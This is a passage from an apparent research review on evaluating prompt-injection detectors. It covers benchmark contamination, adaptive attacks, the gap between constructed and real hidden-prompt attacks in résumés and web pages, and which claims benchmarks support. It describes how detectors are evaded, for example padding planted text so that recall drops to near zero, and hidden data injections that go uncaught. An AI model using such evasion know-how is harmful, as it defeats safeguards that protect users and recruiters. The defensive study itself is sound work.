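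Collected attacks are harder to share than constructed ones because they belong to other people:

| | Résumé study | Web study |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Code for both detectors, analysis scripts, prompts and short examples | About 15,300 payloads with labels, and the scripts |
| Withheld | The résumés | Web addresses and other identifying details |
| Access to the full data | None, for privacy and contractual reasons | By application to the researchers |

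Outside researchers therefore cannot rerun the résumé study. They can replicate it by applying its detectors to another collection, but a different result would be hard to interpret because both the applicants and the sampling frame, the pool from which researchers draw their sample, would have changed. The study itself already has this problem. hireEZ knows how many résumés pass through its matching product each month, but not how many reach the tracking systems, which also receive them from job boards, company websites, employee referrals and other software. If a later sample contained fewer attacks, applicants might have become more honest, or the mix of sources might have changed.

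Several substitutes can partly make up for what is missing. Examples without personal details show how applicants word their attacks, but outsiders can't calculate a rate from them. hireEZ could publish a hash of each résumé so an auditor could later confirm that the company had used the same files. It could also run other researchers' detectors on its own computers and return only the counts. That would allow a fair comparison on real documents, but the researchers would have to trust hireEZ's labels and could not examine the errors.

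The web payloads are enough for studying wording and templates, but repeating the compliance trials requires whole pages. An archived crawl makes this partly possible. Khodayari and colleagues identify the Common Crawl archive they used and explain how they selected about half of it. Each of 50 workers took every fiftieth file, up to a limit of 25 million addresses. Other researchers could probably reconstruct nearly the same half and search it for the published payloads. They would also recover many of the withheld addresses, so withholding them gives website owners only limited protection. The Censys and Shodan results can't be reconstructed this way because searches on those services return different results over time.

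The live pages are a poor substitute for the crawled copies. In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages that had injections in ordinary HTML elements and could no longer find 1,583 of the 4,608 injections (34%). One reason was that sites had deactivated listings. Some sites may also have shown automated browsers a different page, so the team checked by hand in a normal browser as well.

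They nevertheless describe injections as highly durable, because older copies in the Internet Archive often already contained them. Among pages with a copy from three months before the crawl, 93.1% had an injection then. The share was 77.3% at six months and 65.8% at twelve. The archive check included pages with injections in HTTP headers, which an operator may set once and leave for years, while the January check covered only HTML elements, some of them in short-lived listings. Many injections last, but researchers who had saved only the page addresses would have lost a third of the HTML examples within three months.

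### Test sets in training data

A public test set is easy to check, but it can also end up in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how this contamination can become visible. Researchers often give a model several solved examples followed by a new question. Some models answered the question and then wrote other questions from the same test set, word for word and with the correct answers, though none of these were in the input.

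The paper examines four public models on 20 general benchmarks, not security tests. It proposes a score that counts every question found to have leaked as wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 30 of those 80 had leaked, its score falls from 80% to 50%. The score is deliberately severe, since the model might have solved some of the 30 anyway. Dropping the leaked questions instead would give 50 of 70, or 71%, but each model would then be tested on a different set of questions.

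Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests but does not prove that security benchmark data has entered detectors' training data. *Gate AI* considers it almost certain that any modern detector based on a large public model has been trained on well-known prompt injection datasets, but does not measure this. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one widely used detector achieved an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and attributes the score to memorisation. An easy test could produce the same score, and comparing the detector's results on the overlapping examples with those on the rest would help distinguish the two explanations.

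In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests to a chatbot for harmful content, on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%, while another dropped by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts.

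Some of the drop could come from the different proportions of harmful prompts in the two sets. By the paper's totals, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. These figures are approximate because the counts for individual sources add up to 100 more than the total. A guardrail that allowed every prompt would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points without any contamination.

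That cannot explain the result for Qwen3Guard. Even if all its errors on the public prompts were missed attacks, it caught at least 85% of the harmful ones, compared with at most 36% of the harmful new prompts. But the new attacks may simply have been harder to recognise. Many presented a harmful request as business or academic work, whereas a large share of the public attacks were jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules) that people had circulated in 2022 and 2023.

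To separate the two explanations, researchers could write new attacks of the same kinds as the public ones, then test newer detectors and one trained before the public prompts appeared on both sets. If the older detector did equally well on both sets while the newer ones did worse on the new attacks, contamination would be the more likely explanation.

Researchers disagree on which tests are new. *GuardNet* uses 200 JailbreakBench examples as a blind test and describes them as unseen by all the detectors it compares, but Young counts JailbreakBench among the public sources that may have leaked into training data.

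Developers can check their training data for leaked test examples. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compares the data used to adapt its security model with two benchmarks for AI agents and finds no shared sequences of ten or more words. This is good evidence that nobody copied test examples into that dataset, but the check does not cover the data used earlier to train the underlying model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) also notes that rephrased questions can often escape such a search. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers who report no contamination also state their method and which data they could examine.

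Benchmark makers can also plant a canary, a unique random string, in their files. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model that can complete the string has probably seen the data. In a labelled attack benchmark, the canary has to appear in harmless files as well as attacks, or it becomes a shortcut like the marker in CrackedPDFs.

An agent with web access might also find the answers during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* cites research in which agents retrieved benchmark questions and answers this way. Keeping the test set out of the training data would not prevent this.

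### How developers and attackers change the result

Developers can fit a detector to a test set without training on it by repeatedly choosing the version that scores best. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have a true recall of 80%. On a set of 100 attacks, the standard deviation of the measured recall is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average by chance. Similar versions tend to make the same errors, so the gain would usually be smaller, but it would still disappear on new attacks.

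Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that defences more generally have become overfitted to existing benchmarks. Meta SecAlign's poor results on their contest attacks fit this explanation, but those attacks may just have been harder to defend against.

A test set can also age because attackers change. LLMail-Inject shows this clearly, because Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the same detectors on attacks from both phases. In this test, they included only attacks that had triggered the email tool:

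| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Language model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The second phase began about five weeks after the first ended. The original classifier's recall fell by 18 percentage points, and the updated version recovered only about six of them. TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activations after the model reads an email, did better on the newer attacks. The judge was best in the first phase, but TaskTracker with Phi-4 overtook it in the second. An old test set can therefore rank detectors in the wrong order as well as overstate how good they are.

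### Private, regenerated and dated test sets

Keeping a test set private prevents most leaks and lets its owner compare every detector on the same files, but others cannot check the labels or look for shortcuts such as the CrackedPDFs marker. Testing a hosted model still sends the examples to its provider, and developers who see many scores can still tune to them. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the organisers of one similar contest had not released its data, and that those of another had released only a subset they considered lower quality. Results from those contests may be sound, but outsiders have little way to verify them.

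Regenerating examples with a new seed takes little effort and makes memorised files useless, but it does not help against a detector that has learned the generator's recurring patterns. New attacks can also be generated from a description of techniques. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort successful attacks from the contest's second phase into 12 families and then to write 500 new ones. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. The new attacks were therefore more than copies, but their success rates are not comparable with those of the original attacks.

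Comparisons between editions also become less precise. With 500 attacks and a success rate of 18%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 1.7 percentage points. Even if two editions were equally difficult, models tested on separate editions would need to differ by nearly five points before chance became an unlikely explanation. When both models face the same attacks, researchers can compare them attack by attack and often detect a smaller difference.

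When a benchmark is released in dated editions, each edition stays fixed, and researchers can use newer ones to test a detector on attacks published after its training ended. A new edition can still contain old text. About two thirds of the archived pages in the web study already had an injection a year before the crawl, so a set dated October 2025 could include many payloads that were in a detector's training data in 2024. Researchers therefore need to compare each edition with earlier ones and remove copies. To see whether scores changed because detectors improved or because attacks got harder, they also need to run some older systems on the new edition. They can't do this if those systems depended on a hosted model that no longer exists.

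None of these remedies makes a fixed set adapt to the defence under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences that held attack success to about 1% on fixed attacks failed against adaptive attackers more than 95% of the time. A low success rate on a fixed set shows that a defence stops those attacks, but gives no upper limit on what an attacker who studies the defence could achieve.

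Adaptive attackers do not always succeed within a limited time. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, which lasted about five weeks, nobody got past all the defences combined when the assistant used GPT-4o mini. Replaying the failed emails today would not show whether new contestants could do better.

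## Whether results on constructed attacks predict results on real ones

Predictive validity is the degree to which results on one test tell us what to expect on another. For an attack benchmark, the other test is a set of real attacks and real harmless documents. The term covers three separate claims:

- Same score: a detector that finds 80% of the constructed attacks also finds about 80% of the real ones.
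- Same ranking: a detector that does better than another on constructed attacks also does better on real ones.
- Same errors: a detector misses the same techniques in real documents as in the benchmark.

A benchmark can rank detectors correctly even if it overstates how many real attacks they find. Suppose three detectors find 95%, 90% and 80% of the constructed attacks, but 60%, 45% and 20% of the real ones. A company that used the benchmark to choose a detector would pick the best one, but it would expect to miss one attack in 20 and would actually miss eight. A detector can also have the same score on constructed and real attacks but miss different kinds. It might find 80% of each set but miss encoded commands in the benchmark and hidden lists of skills in real résumés. A developer who relied on the benchmark would then work on detecting encoded commands instead of hidden lists of skills.

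Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. For *k* detectors, it compares the number of pairs that are in the same order in both tests, *S*, with the number in opposite orders, *D*:

τ = (*S* − *D*) / (*k*(*k* − 1)/2).

The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if they rank the detectors identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Many comparisons include only three or four detectors. Three detectors have only six possible orders, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking one time in six.

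The evidence on all three claims is indirect for hidden prompts. Software testers have studied the same problem for longer and have directly compared artificial faults with real ones.

### Artificial faults in software

Software testers want to know how many faults a set of tests would find, but they rarely know all the faults in a program. They therefore make many copies of the program, each with one small artificial fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. These copies are called mutants, and the share of mutants that the tests detect is the mutation score. The method assumes that tests that fail to detect mutants will probably also miss real bugs, as *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) states explicitly.

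Andrews (2005) found that program-generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. People may choose faults they find interesting or difficult, and people who write attacks by hand could do the same.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested the assumption on a larger scale. They found 1,179 revisions of five open-source Java programs that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept 357 faults that a test could reproduce and whose fix they could separate from other changes. They generated 230,000 mutants by replacing constants, replacing operators, changing branch conditions and deleting statements.

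For each fault, they compared two versions of the developers' tests that differed by a single test, the one that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, adding this test should raise the mutation score. It did in 362 of 480 pairs (75%), but the result depended on whether the added test ran any code that the others had not:

| Added test | Pairs | Mutation score rose | Additional mutants detected, on average |
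|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no new code | 258 | 153 (59%) | 2 |
| Ran new code | 222 | 209 (94%) | 28 |

A test that runs more of the program detects more mutants whether or not it finds a real fault, so the 59% is the fairer figure. It still lacks a comparison with new tests that exposed no real fault, which might also have raised the score. A second experiment addressed this with 35,141 automatically generated test suites. For 194 faults, some suites found the fault and others missed it. Mutation scores correlated with finding the real fault, and the amount of code the suites ran did not fully explain the correlation.

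This is evidence that test suites would rank the same on mutants as on real faults, but not that their scores would match. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Just and colleagues left them in because they lower every suite's score alike and do not affect comparisons. A mutation score of 80% therefore does not mean that the tests would find 80% of real faults.

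The mutants matched the real faults only in part. For 95 of the 357 faults (27%), the test that exposed the fault detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues concluded that better mutants could represent 32 of these faults, for example by swapping two arguments of the same type. For the other 63, they found no obvious small change that would produce a suitable mutant, so a test suite could detect every mutant and still miss such faults.

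EvoSuite, one of the test generators, can aim either to run every branch of a program or to detect mutants. Its stricter mutant mode produced an average of 171 tests per suite, compared with 21 in branch mode, but the share of suites that found the real fault was only slightly higher, at 24.1% against 21.1%. Across all suites, this mutant mode found 152 of 350 faults and branch mode found 156 of 352.

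The real faults are also a selected group. Developers had noticed and fixed all of them, and most of the original 1,179 candidates were dropped. The set therefore omits faults that nobody noticed, just as an in-the-wild corpus omits attacks that no filter finds.

### Inserted bugs and bug-finding tools

Fuzzers look for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs. Comparing them requires bugs whose causes and triggering inputs are known, and *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* explains that these are hard to collect in real programs at a meaningful scale. Many researchers have instead used LAVA-M, a set of programs with automatically inserted bugs that ordinary inputs are extremely unlikely to trigger. They used it for years before anyone compared inserted and natural bugs on a large scale.

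*Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) reports that a fuzzer called QSYM detected 82 times more inserted bugs in LAVA-M than AFL, an older and widely used fuzzer, but did poorly on real bugs in a Google test suite, with a detection figure of 26%. The paper also found that the original AFL outperformed most of the academic variants when several copies ran in parallel, as is common in industry.

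The factor of 82 should not be taken too literally, because a ratio becomes very large when the weaker tool finds almost nothing. Still, the size of QSYM's lead on inserted bugs poorly predicted its performance on real ones. The parallel runs also suggest that laboratory experiments can rank tools in the wrong order for industrial use, although the run conditions may explain this as much as the choice of bugs.

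### Detectors tested on unfamiliar datasets

Studies of prompt injection detectors have mostly compared results on one test collection with results on another, not with results on a representative sample of real documents. This is a weaker test of whether benchmark scores predict real performance, but if a detector's score on one collection does not predict its score on another, there is little reason to expect it to predict performance on real documents.

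Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included prompt injections, jailbreaks, directly harmful requests and harmless text. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained probes on the internal activations of four language models and tested the probes in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, a probe is trained on four fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest, so both parts contain prompts from the same datasets. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, a probe is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the one left out, and this is repeated for each dataset.

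| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

AUC was about 8 to 17 percentage points lower on unseen datasets than in cross-validation. Llama moved from last place in cross-validation to a close second on unseen datasets, passing the two Qwen models, while the other three models kept their order. The cross-validation ranking was hardly meaningful, because all four scores were within 0.003 of each other and close to the maximum.

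Shortcuts could explain the gap, but the evidence is mixed and Fomin does not claim that they cause it. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets can infer the label from it. A separate classifier could identify the dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. But the gap was also large, at 12.5 percentage points of accuracy, for five datasets that contain substantial shares of both attacks and harmless prompts. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the Llama probe's AUC by only 0.1 points, possibly because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for improving performance on unfamiliar data did not close the gap.

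A dataset's label quality did not predict how well results would carry over to it. HiddenLayer recommends a dataset from the company Qualifire for its apparently low label noise. The Llama probe classified 95.8% of the Qualifire test prompts correctly after training on other prompts from that dataset, but 77.8% without such training. HiddenLayer advises caution with the deepset collection because of its narrow subject matter, yet accuracy there fell only from 80.2% to 77.7%. These comparisons are approximate because the two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples.

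Errors varied even more than scores. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks placed in the output of an agent's tools. When it was left out of training, the probe on Llama detected 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the cross-validation scores alone, which were 0.996 and 0.998.

Fomin warns that even the leave-one-dataset-out test can be too optimistic if the datasets share construction methods. If the datasets do not represent the traffic a detector will face, the estimate can be too high or too low.

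### Carrying a threshold to new data

AUC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, chose thresholds for three published detectors on the deepset collection, so that each flagged about 1% of its harmless prompts. He then applied the same thresholds to other data. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each cell gives recall, followed by the false-positive rate:

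| Test data | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset prompts, used to set the threshold | 45% / 1% | 47% / 1% | 16% / 1% |
| Documents with injected scams or misinformation | 35% / 40% | 78% / 15% | 10% / 3% |
| Documents with injected commands to change the output | 31% / 40% | 31% / 15% | 3% / 3% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 86% / 1% | 99% / 17% | 92% / 20% |
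| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | – / 46% | – / 19% | – / 13% |

The scores did not carry over. If 1% of inputs were attacks, about 32% of the inputs flagged by the larger Prompt Guard 2 would be attacks at the detection and false-positive rates measured on deepset, but only about 2% would be at the rates measured on documents with commands to change the output. ProtectAI-v2 flagged harmless documents more often than documents with attacks, so attacks would make up a larger share of the documents it passed than of those it flagged.

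Whether the ranking carried over depends on the measure. By AUC, the larger Prompt Guard 2 ranked first in every comparison, while ProtectAI-v2 ranked second on deepset and the jailbreaks but third on both sets of documents. By recall, ProtectAI-v2 always ranked first or second on attacks in documents, because its many false alarms do not affect recall.

Biswas also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector by asking it whether a text contained an injection. Its AUC fell only from 0.960 on the deepset prompts to 0.909 on the documents with commands to change the output, but its recall dropped from 69% to about 20% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. The model could still distinguish most attacks from harmless documents, but the old threshold was too strict for the new data. An operator could partly correct this by choosing a new threshold on real harmless documents, which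 are easy to obtain. A new threshold would not help ProtectAI-v2, whose AUC on the same documents was 0.424, which is worse than chance.

All three detectors gave the attacks they missed scores close to zero on every dataset, and Biswas concludes that they classify missed attacks as harmless with near-certainty whatever the data. The low scores are not good evidence that the errors themselves stayed the same, because they follow largely from the choice of thresholds. A detector misses an attack only if its score is below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the average score of missed attacks had to be below 0.028 on every dataset.

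### PromptGuard on résumés and synthetic PDFs

PromptGuard is one of the few detectors with published results on both real and constructed hidden prompts. Its recall was 0.050 on the 100 real attacks in the test by Zhang and colleagues and 0.252 on the synthetic PDFs made by Thienpreecha and Subramanian. It is tempting to conclude that real attacks are five times harder to detect, but the two tests differ in too many ways:

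| | Real résumés | Synthetic PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Résumés, some of them long | One-page forms, memos and similar documents |
| Payloads | Probably about 90% data injections | Instructions |
| Selection of attacks | Both of the study's own detectors had flagged them | All attacks in the test set |
| Version of PromptGuard | The paper cites the original | The paper cites the original and Prompt Guard 2 |

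The payloads alone could account for the gap. If a share *w* of the attacks are instruction injections, overall recall is

*r* = *w r*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) *r*_d,

where *r*ᵢ is recall for instruction injections and *r*_d is recall for data injections. Suppose that PromptGuard finds 25.2% of instruction injections in résumés, as it did in the PDFs, and no data injections. With *w* at about 10%, its recall would be 2.5%. The observed 5% is higher, though with only 100 attacks the difference could easily be chance.

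PromptGuard may even have done better on real instruction injections than on synthetic ones. Data injections look like harmless résumés once extracted, and PromptGuard rarely flagged harmless résumés, so all five of its detections may have been instruction injections. If so, its recall on the roughly ten instruction injections was about 50%, although that is too few cases for a reliable estimate.

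The other differences could push the results in either direction. If the synthetic text still contained the generator's markers when PromptGuard received it, those markers may have made the attacks look more suspicious, and a short payload may be harder to detect in a long résumé. The version also matters. In tests by Biswas, the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 found 78% and 10% of the same injected scams and misinformation. The synthetic result would therefore have been a poor forecast of recall on real résumés, but the comparison does not show that the synthetic documents were the reason.

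### Why some constructed examples predict better than others

The successful and unsuccessful cases suggest two conditions under which results on constructed examples predict results on real ones well. The same properties should make both kinds of example easy or hard to detect, and the system under test should not have been fitted to the method of construction.

The mutants largely meet both conditions. Many real faults, like mutants, are small slips in otherwise working code, and the developers who wrote the original tests were trying to find faults in their programs, not mutants. Consistent with this explanation, prediction failed for the 63 real faults that no obvious small change could imitate. It also weakened when EvoSuite generated tests specifically to detect mutants.

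A high score can reflect familiarity with a type of attack more than the realism of the examples. One technique produced all the inserted bugs in LAVA-M, so a fuzzer that handles this technique well can find many of them whatever its other abilities. In the DARPA intrusion-detection data, the artificial background traffic made attacks easy to recognise by clues that would have failed on a real network. The probes Fomin tested had trained on the same datasets that cross-validation used for testing. The detectors did well on jailbreaks, which Biswas describes as close to the data they were built to catch.

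The faults inserted by hand are harder to explain this way. They were more difficult to detect than real faults, although nobody had tailored the tests to them. This is compatible with the first condition if people tend to choose unusually difficult faults, but Andrews offers no proof of that. Realistic examples can still give the wrong score if people select them for difficulty.

The way the attacks were constructed cannot explain the InjecAgent result. The two probes were trained on the same datasets and tested on the same unseen attacks, but one detected nearly all of them and the other detected none. The model behind the probe must therefore matter too. How well a benchmark predicts results on real attacks depends on the type of detector as well as the benchmark, so evidence from one detector may not apply to another.

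The explanation was also fitted to a handful of known cases, and it is easier to find an explanation that fits so few cases than to confirm it. A better test would be to use it to predict which benchmark results will carry over to real documents before anyone has measured them there.

### What a direct test for hidden prompts would require

A direct test would run the same detectors on constructed and real attacks. Researchers would have to fix the detector versions, extraction software and thresholds before seeing any results on real documents. They would also need more than three detectors, preferably of different kinds, such as text classifiers, programs that examine file structure, and programs that compare the extracted text with the rendered page. Five unrelated detectors can be ranked in 120 different orders, so their rankings on constructed and real attacks would be very unlikely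 to match completely by chance.

The real attacks must come from a search that does not favour any detector in the test, unlike the résumés that Zhang and colleagues selected with their own two detectors. The most neutral method is to draw documents at random and have people compare all the extracted text with the rendered pages. To distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 70% with reasonable reliability, researchers need about 290 attacks in each set. At a prevalence of 1%, they would need to examine about 29,000 real documents to find that many.

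Reviewers could reduce the work by checking every document flagged by at least one of several very different filters, along with a random sample of the rest. If they checked 1,000 of 60,000 unflagged documents, each attack they found there would represent 60. One or two such attacks could considerably change every detector's estimated recall, so the sample would have to be fairly large.

To learn why results differ, researchers also need to vary the carrier and the payload separately:

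| | Constructed payload | Real payload |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed carrier | An ordinary synthetic benchmark | Tests the effect of authentic wording |
| Real carrier | Tests the effect of authentic documents | Attacks as found |

If recall falls when real payloads replace constructed ones in the same carriers, the payloads are responsible, while a fall when the same payloads move from synthetic to real documents is due to the carriers. The concealment technique has to stay the same in these comparisons, or it becomes a third possible cause. Some payloads depend on their surroundings, such as text copied from a job advertisement, and researchers would have to move these with their context or analyse them separately.

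Testing whether the errors match is the most demanding part because it requires enough real attacks of each type. Zhang and colleagues found roughly 140 instruction injections, about half the number needed to detect a ten-point difference in recall. A reliable comparison for this type of attack would probably need résumés from several recruitment companies.

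## Which claims a constructed benchmark can support

Until someone runs the same detectors on constructed and real attacks, people who use a constructed benchmark have to work out for themselves which conclusions its results allow. The answer depends on how much a claim assumes. The claim that a detector missed a particular file assumes very little, while the claim that most of its alarms are real assumes a good deal about documents that nobody tested. The table lists nine common claims, beginning with those that assume least:

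| Claim | Main premises | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| This detector misses this example | The label is right, and the detector received the intended file | Constructed |
| This change made the detector worse | Nothing else changed, and the difference exceeds random variation | Constructed |
| Detector A beats detector B on these techniques | Both faced the same examples under comparable conditions | Constructed |
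| This component causes the improvement | Only the component differs, and it works in the test as it would in use | Constructed, with the real target system |
| Recall on known techniques is *r* | The sample is large and varied enough, and contains no shortcut | Constructed, if the claim is limited to constructed examples |
| Recall in use is *r* | Recall for each technique carries over, and the technique mix is known | Constructed and real attacks |
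| A flagged document is probably an attack | Recall, false-positive rate and prevalence are all known for the documents in use | Real harmless documents and an estimate of prevalence, as well as recall in use |
| Attacks are common or rising | The sample represents the documents in question, and the method stays the same over time | Real documents |
| The system is safe | No attacker can find a way through | No test set is enough |

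### Single failures and the effect of a change

To show that a detector misses an example, researchers need the file, a correct label, and the detector's version and threshold. The file doesn't have to be typical of what applicants produce. If a vendor claims that its detector catches all white text, one missed file refutes the claim.

Even a modest claim based on a benchmark can fail if the detectors receive the wrong text or the labels are debatable. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and judge whether an attacker has taken control. An earlier version of their program matched each call to its result by an identifier that some models left empty or used twice, so the detectors received the wrong text for some steps. Some labels were also debatable. Of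 the 2,294 runs from AgentDojo labeled as hijacked, 101 came from attacks meant to stop the agent from finishing its task. AgentDojo labels such a run as hijacked whenever the task is unfinished, even if the agent would have failed without the attack.

The claim that a change made a detector worse also assumes that nothing else changed. Constructed examples suit this claim well because researchers can alter one property of a file and leave the rest alone. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that the attacker had planted in each hijacked run. Recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for a logistic regression, and from 68.2% to zero for a neural network that reads the sequence of calls. Both had learned to associate short tool results with hijacking, probably because of a quirk in the program that generated the data. The experiment shows that padding defeats these detectors,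 but the researchers did not test whether a padded attack would still hijack an agent.

Smaller effects are easy to confuse with random variation. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 calls to each of two language models used as detectors, the verdicts agreed in only 97% of cases. If 3% of such verdicts change after a software update, the update may therefore have had no effect. Comparing results file by file helps distinguish real effects from random variation. Suppose 20 verdicts change after an update, 15 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the update had not affected accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

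### Comparing detectors and components

A fair comparison between two detectors requires the same examples and comparable thresholds. *PIDS-Bench* compares the detectors trained for the study only with one another, because outside detectors use different decision rules. A detector trained on output from the benchmark's generator also has an advantage, as the hybrid detector had over PromptGuard on CrackedPDFs.

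Even a fair result holds only for the conditions tested. Abbasi and colleagues compared two logistic regression detectors. One used general features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the results, and the other also counted calls to each tool. With familiar tools, the fuller detector had the better AUC, 0.879 against 0.830. When the researchers hid all the tool names to imitate unfamiliar tools, its AUC dropped to 0.787, while the simpler detector stayed at 0.830. With about half the names hidden, the two were almost equal. A company whose agents use mostly its own tools would choose the wrong detector if it saw only the first result.

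To show that a component causes an improvement, researchers have to add or remove that component alone. Abbasi and colleagues did this by training their neural network with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by the code for an unknown tool. AUC rose from 0.674 to 0.794 when the test hid every tool name, but hardly changed (0.936 to 0.943) when every name was visible. This is good evidence that the altered training helped this network on this synthetic dataset. The benefit may be smaller on other data. The researchers could not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two logistic regressions on recorded AgentDojo runs, so unfamiliar tools may cause less trouble there.

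The component also has to work in the test as it would in use. The fence in the *ResumeShield* ablation did not, because the simulated screener could not follow any instructions inside it.

### From recall on known techniques to recall in use

The detector in *ResumeShield* caught every attack from eight of the nine techniques but only half of those in plain visible text, missing four attacks in total. Its overall recall of 94.4% depends on the benchmark having the same number of examples, eight, for each technique. If half of all attacks used plain visible text, the same detector would catch about 75% of them overall.

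The perfect scores also leave the true recall uncertain. If a detector's true recall for a technique is ρ, it flags all eight independent examples with probability ρ⁸, which falls below 5% only when ρ is less than 69%. A detector that scores eight out of eight could therefore still miss almost a third of such attacks. The uncertainty is greater if the examples share wording.

To estimate recall in use, researchers can extend the calculation for PromptGuard to any number of techniques, weighting the recall *r*ᵢ for each technique by its share *w*ᵢ of real attacks:

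*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ.

Constructed examples can provide estimates of *r*ᵢ, provided that they are as easy or as hard to detect as real attacks of the same kind. The shares have to come from real attacks. Among the manipulated résumés that Zhang and colleagues detected in hireEZ's matching product, 90.5% contained data injections, which *ResumeShield* does not test. Let *x* be the detector's unknown recall on data injections, and suppose that the measured 94.4% applies to the rest. Then

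*r* = 0.905*x* + 0.095 × 0.944 = 0.905*x* + 0.090.

The detector's recall in use is 9% if it catches no data injections and 99.5% if it catches all of them. With the shares from the applicant tracking systems, where 95.7% of attacks were data injections, the range is 4% to 99.8%. Adding more examples of the techniques already in the benchmark would not narrow these ranges, because each range is as wide as the share of attacks that nobody tested.

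The shares are uncertain too, because they cover only attacks that one detector found. The calculation also assumes that real instruction injections use the same mix of hiding methods as the benchmark, which gives each method equal weight.

### Would a detector of hidden text catch hidden skills?

*ResumeShield* gives a reason to expect a result near the top of the range. Parts of its detector detect invisible elements, invisible characters and words that mix alphabets, regardless of what the text means. A list of skills in white text should therefore trigger them just as an instruction in white text does.

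The argument is plausible, and some evidence from real files supports it. The first stage of Zhang and colleagues' rule-based detector also examines only appearance, and most of the attacks they found with it were data injections. But that detector was designed for PDFs, which the first version of ResumeShield cannot read.

Researchers could test this by replacing the hidden instruction in each benchmark file with a list of skills, while keeping the rest of the file and the hiding method the same. If the detector flags just as many files, the meaning of the hidden text has little effect on its results. They would then need to run the detector on real résumés that contain hidden skills, since applicants may hide text in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

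The test also needs harmless hidden text, because a detector that ignores the text's meaning will flag a watermark fragment as readily as an attack. About 0.9% of the harmless résumés from hireEZ contained hidden text by accident. A detector that flagged all résumés with hidden text and no others would catch every hidden attack and have a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. If 1% of résumés contained a hidden attack, the detector's precision would be 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.009), or about 53%, so nearly half of the applicants it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

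### When a flagged document is probably an attack

Whether a flagged document is probably an attack depends on precision, which combines recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Neither *r* nor *f* depends on prevalence, as Biswas points out, so researchers can carry both over to a different prevalence, provided that the attacks and the harmless documents stay the same in kind. With the rates that Thienpreecha and Subramanian measured on CrackedPDFs, *r* = 0.998 and *f* = 0.040, one million documents would give these results:

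| Prevalence | Attacks flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, as in the test set | 332,667 | 26,667 | 93% |
| 1%, roughly as in the résumés | 9,980 | 39,600 | 20% |
| 8 per million, as in the web crawl | 8 | 40,000 | 0.02% |

In the last row, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. The row combines a detector for attacks in PDFs with the rate of injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages, so it only illustrates what the formula gives when attacks are very rare.

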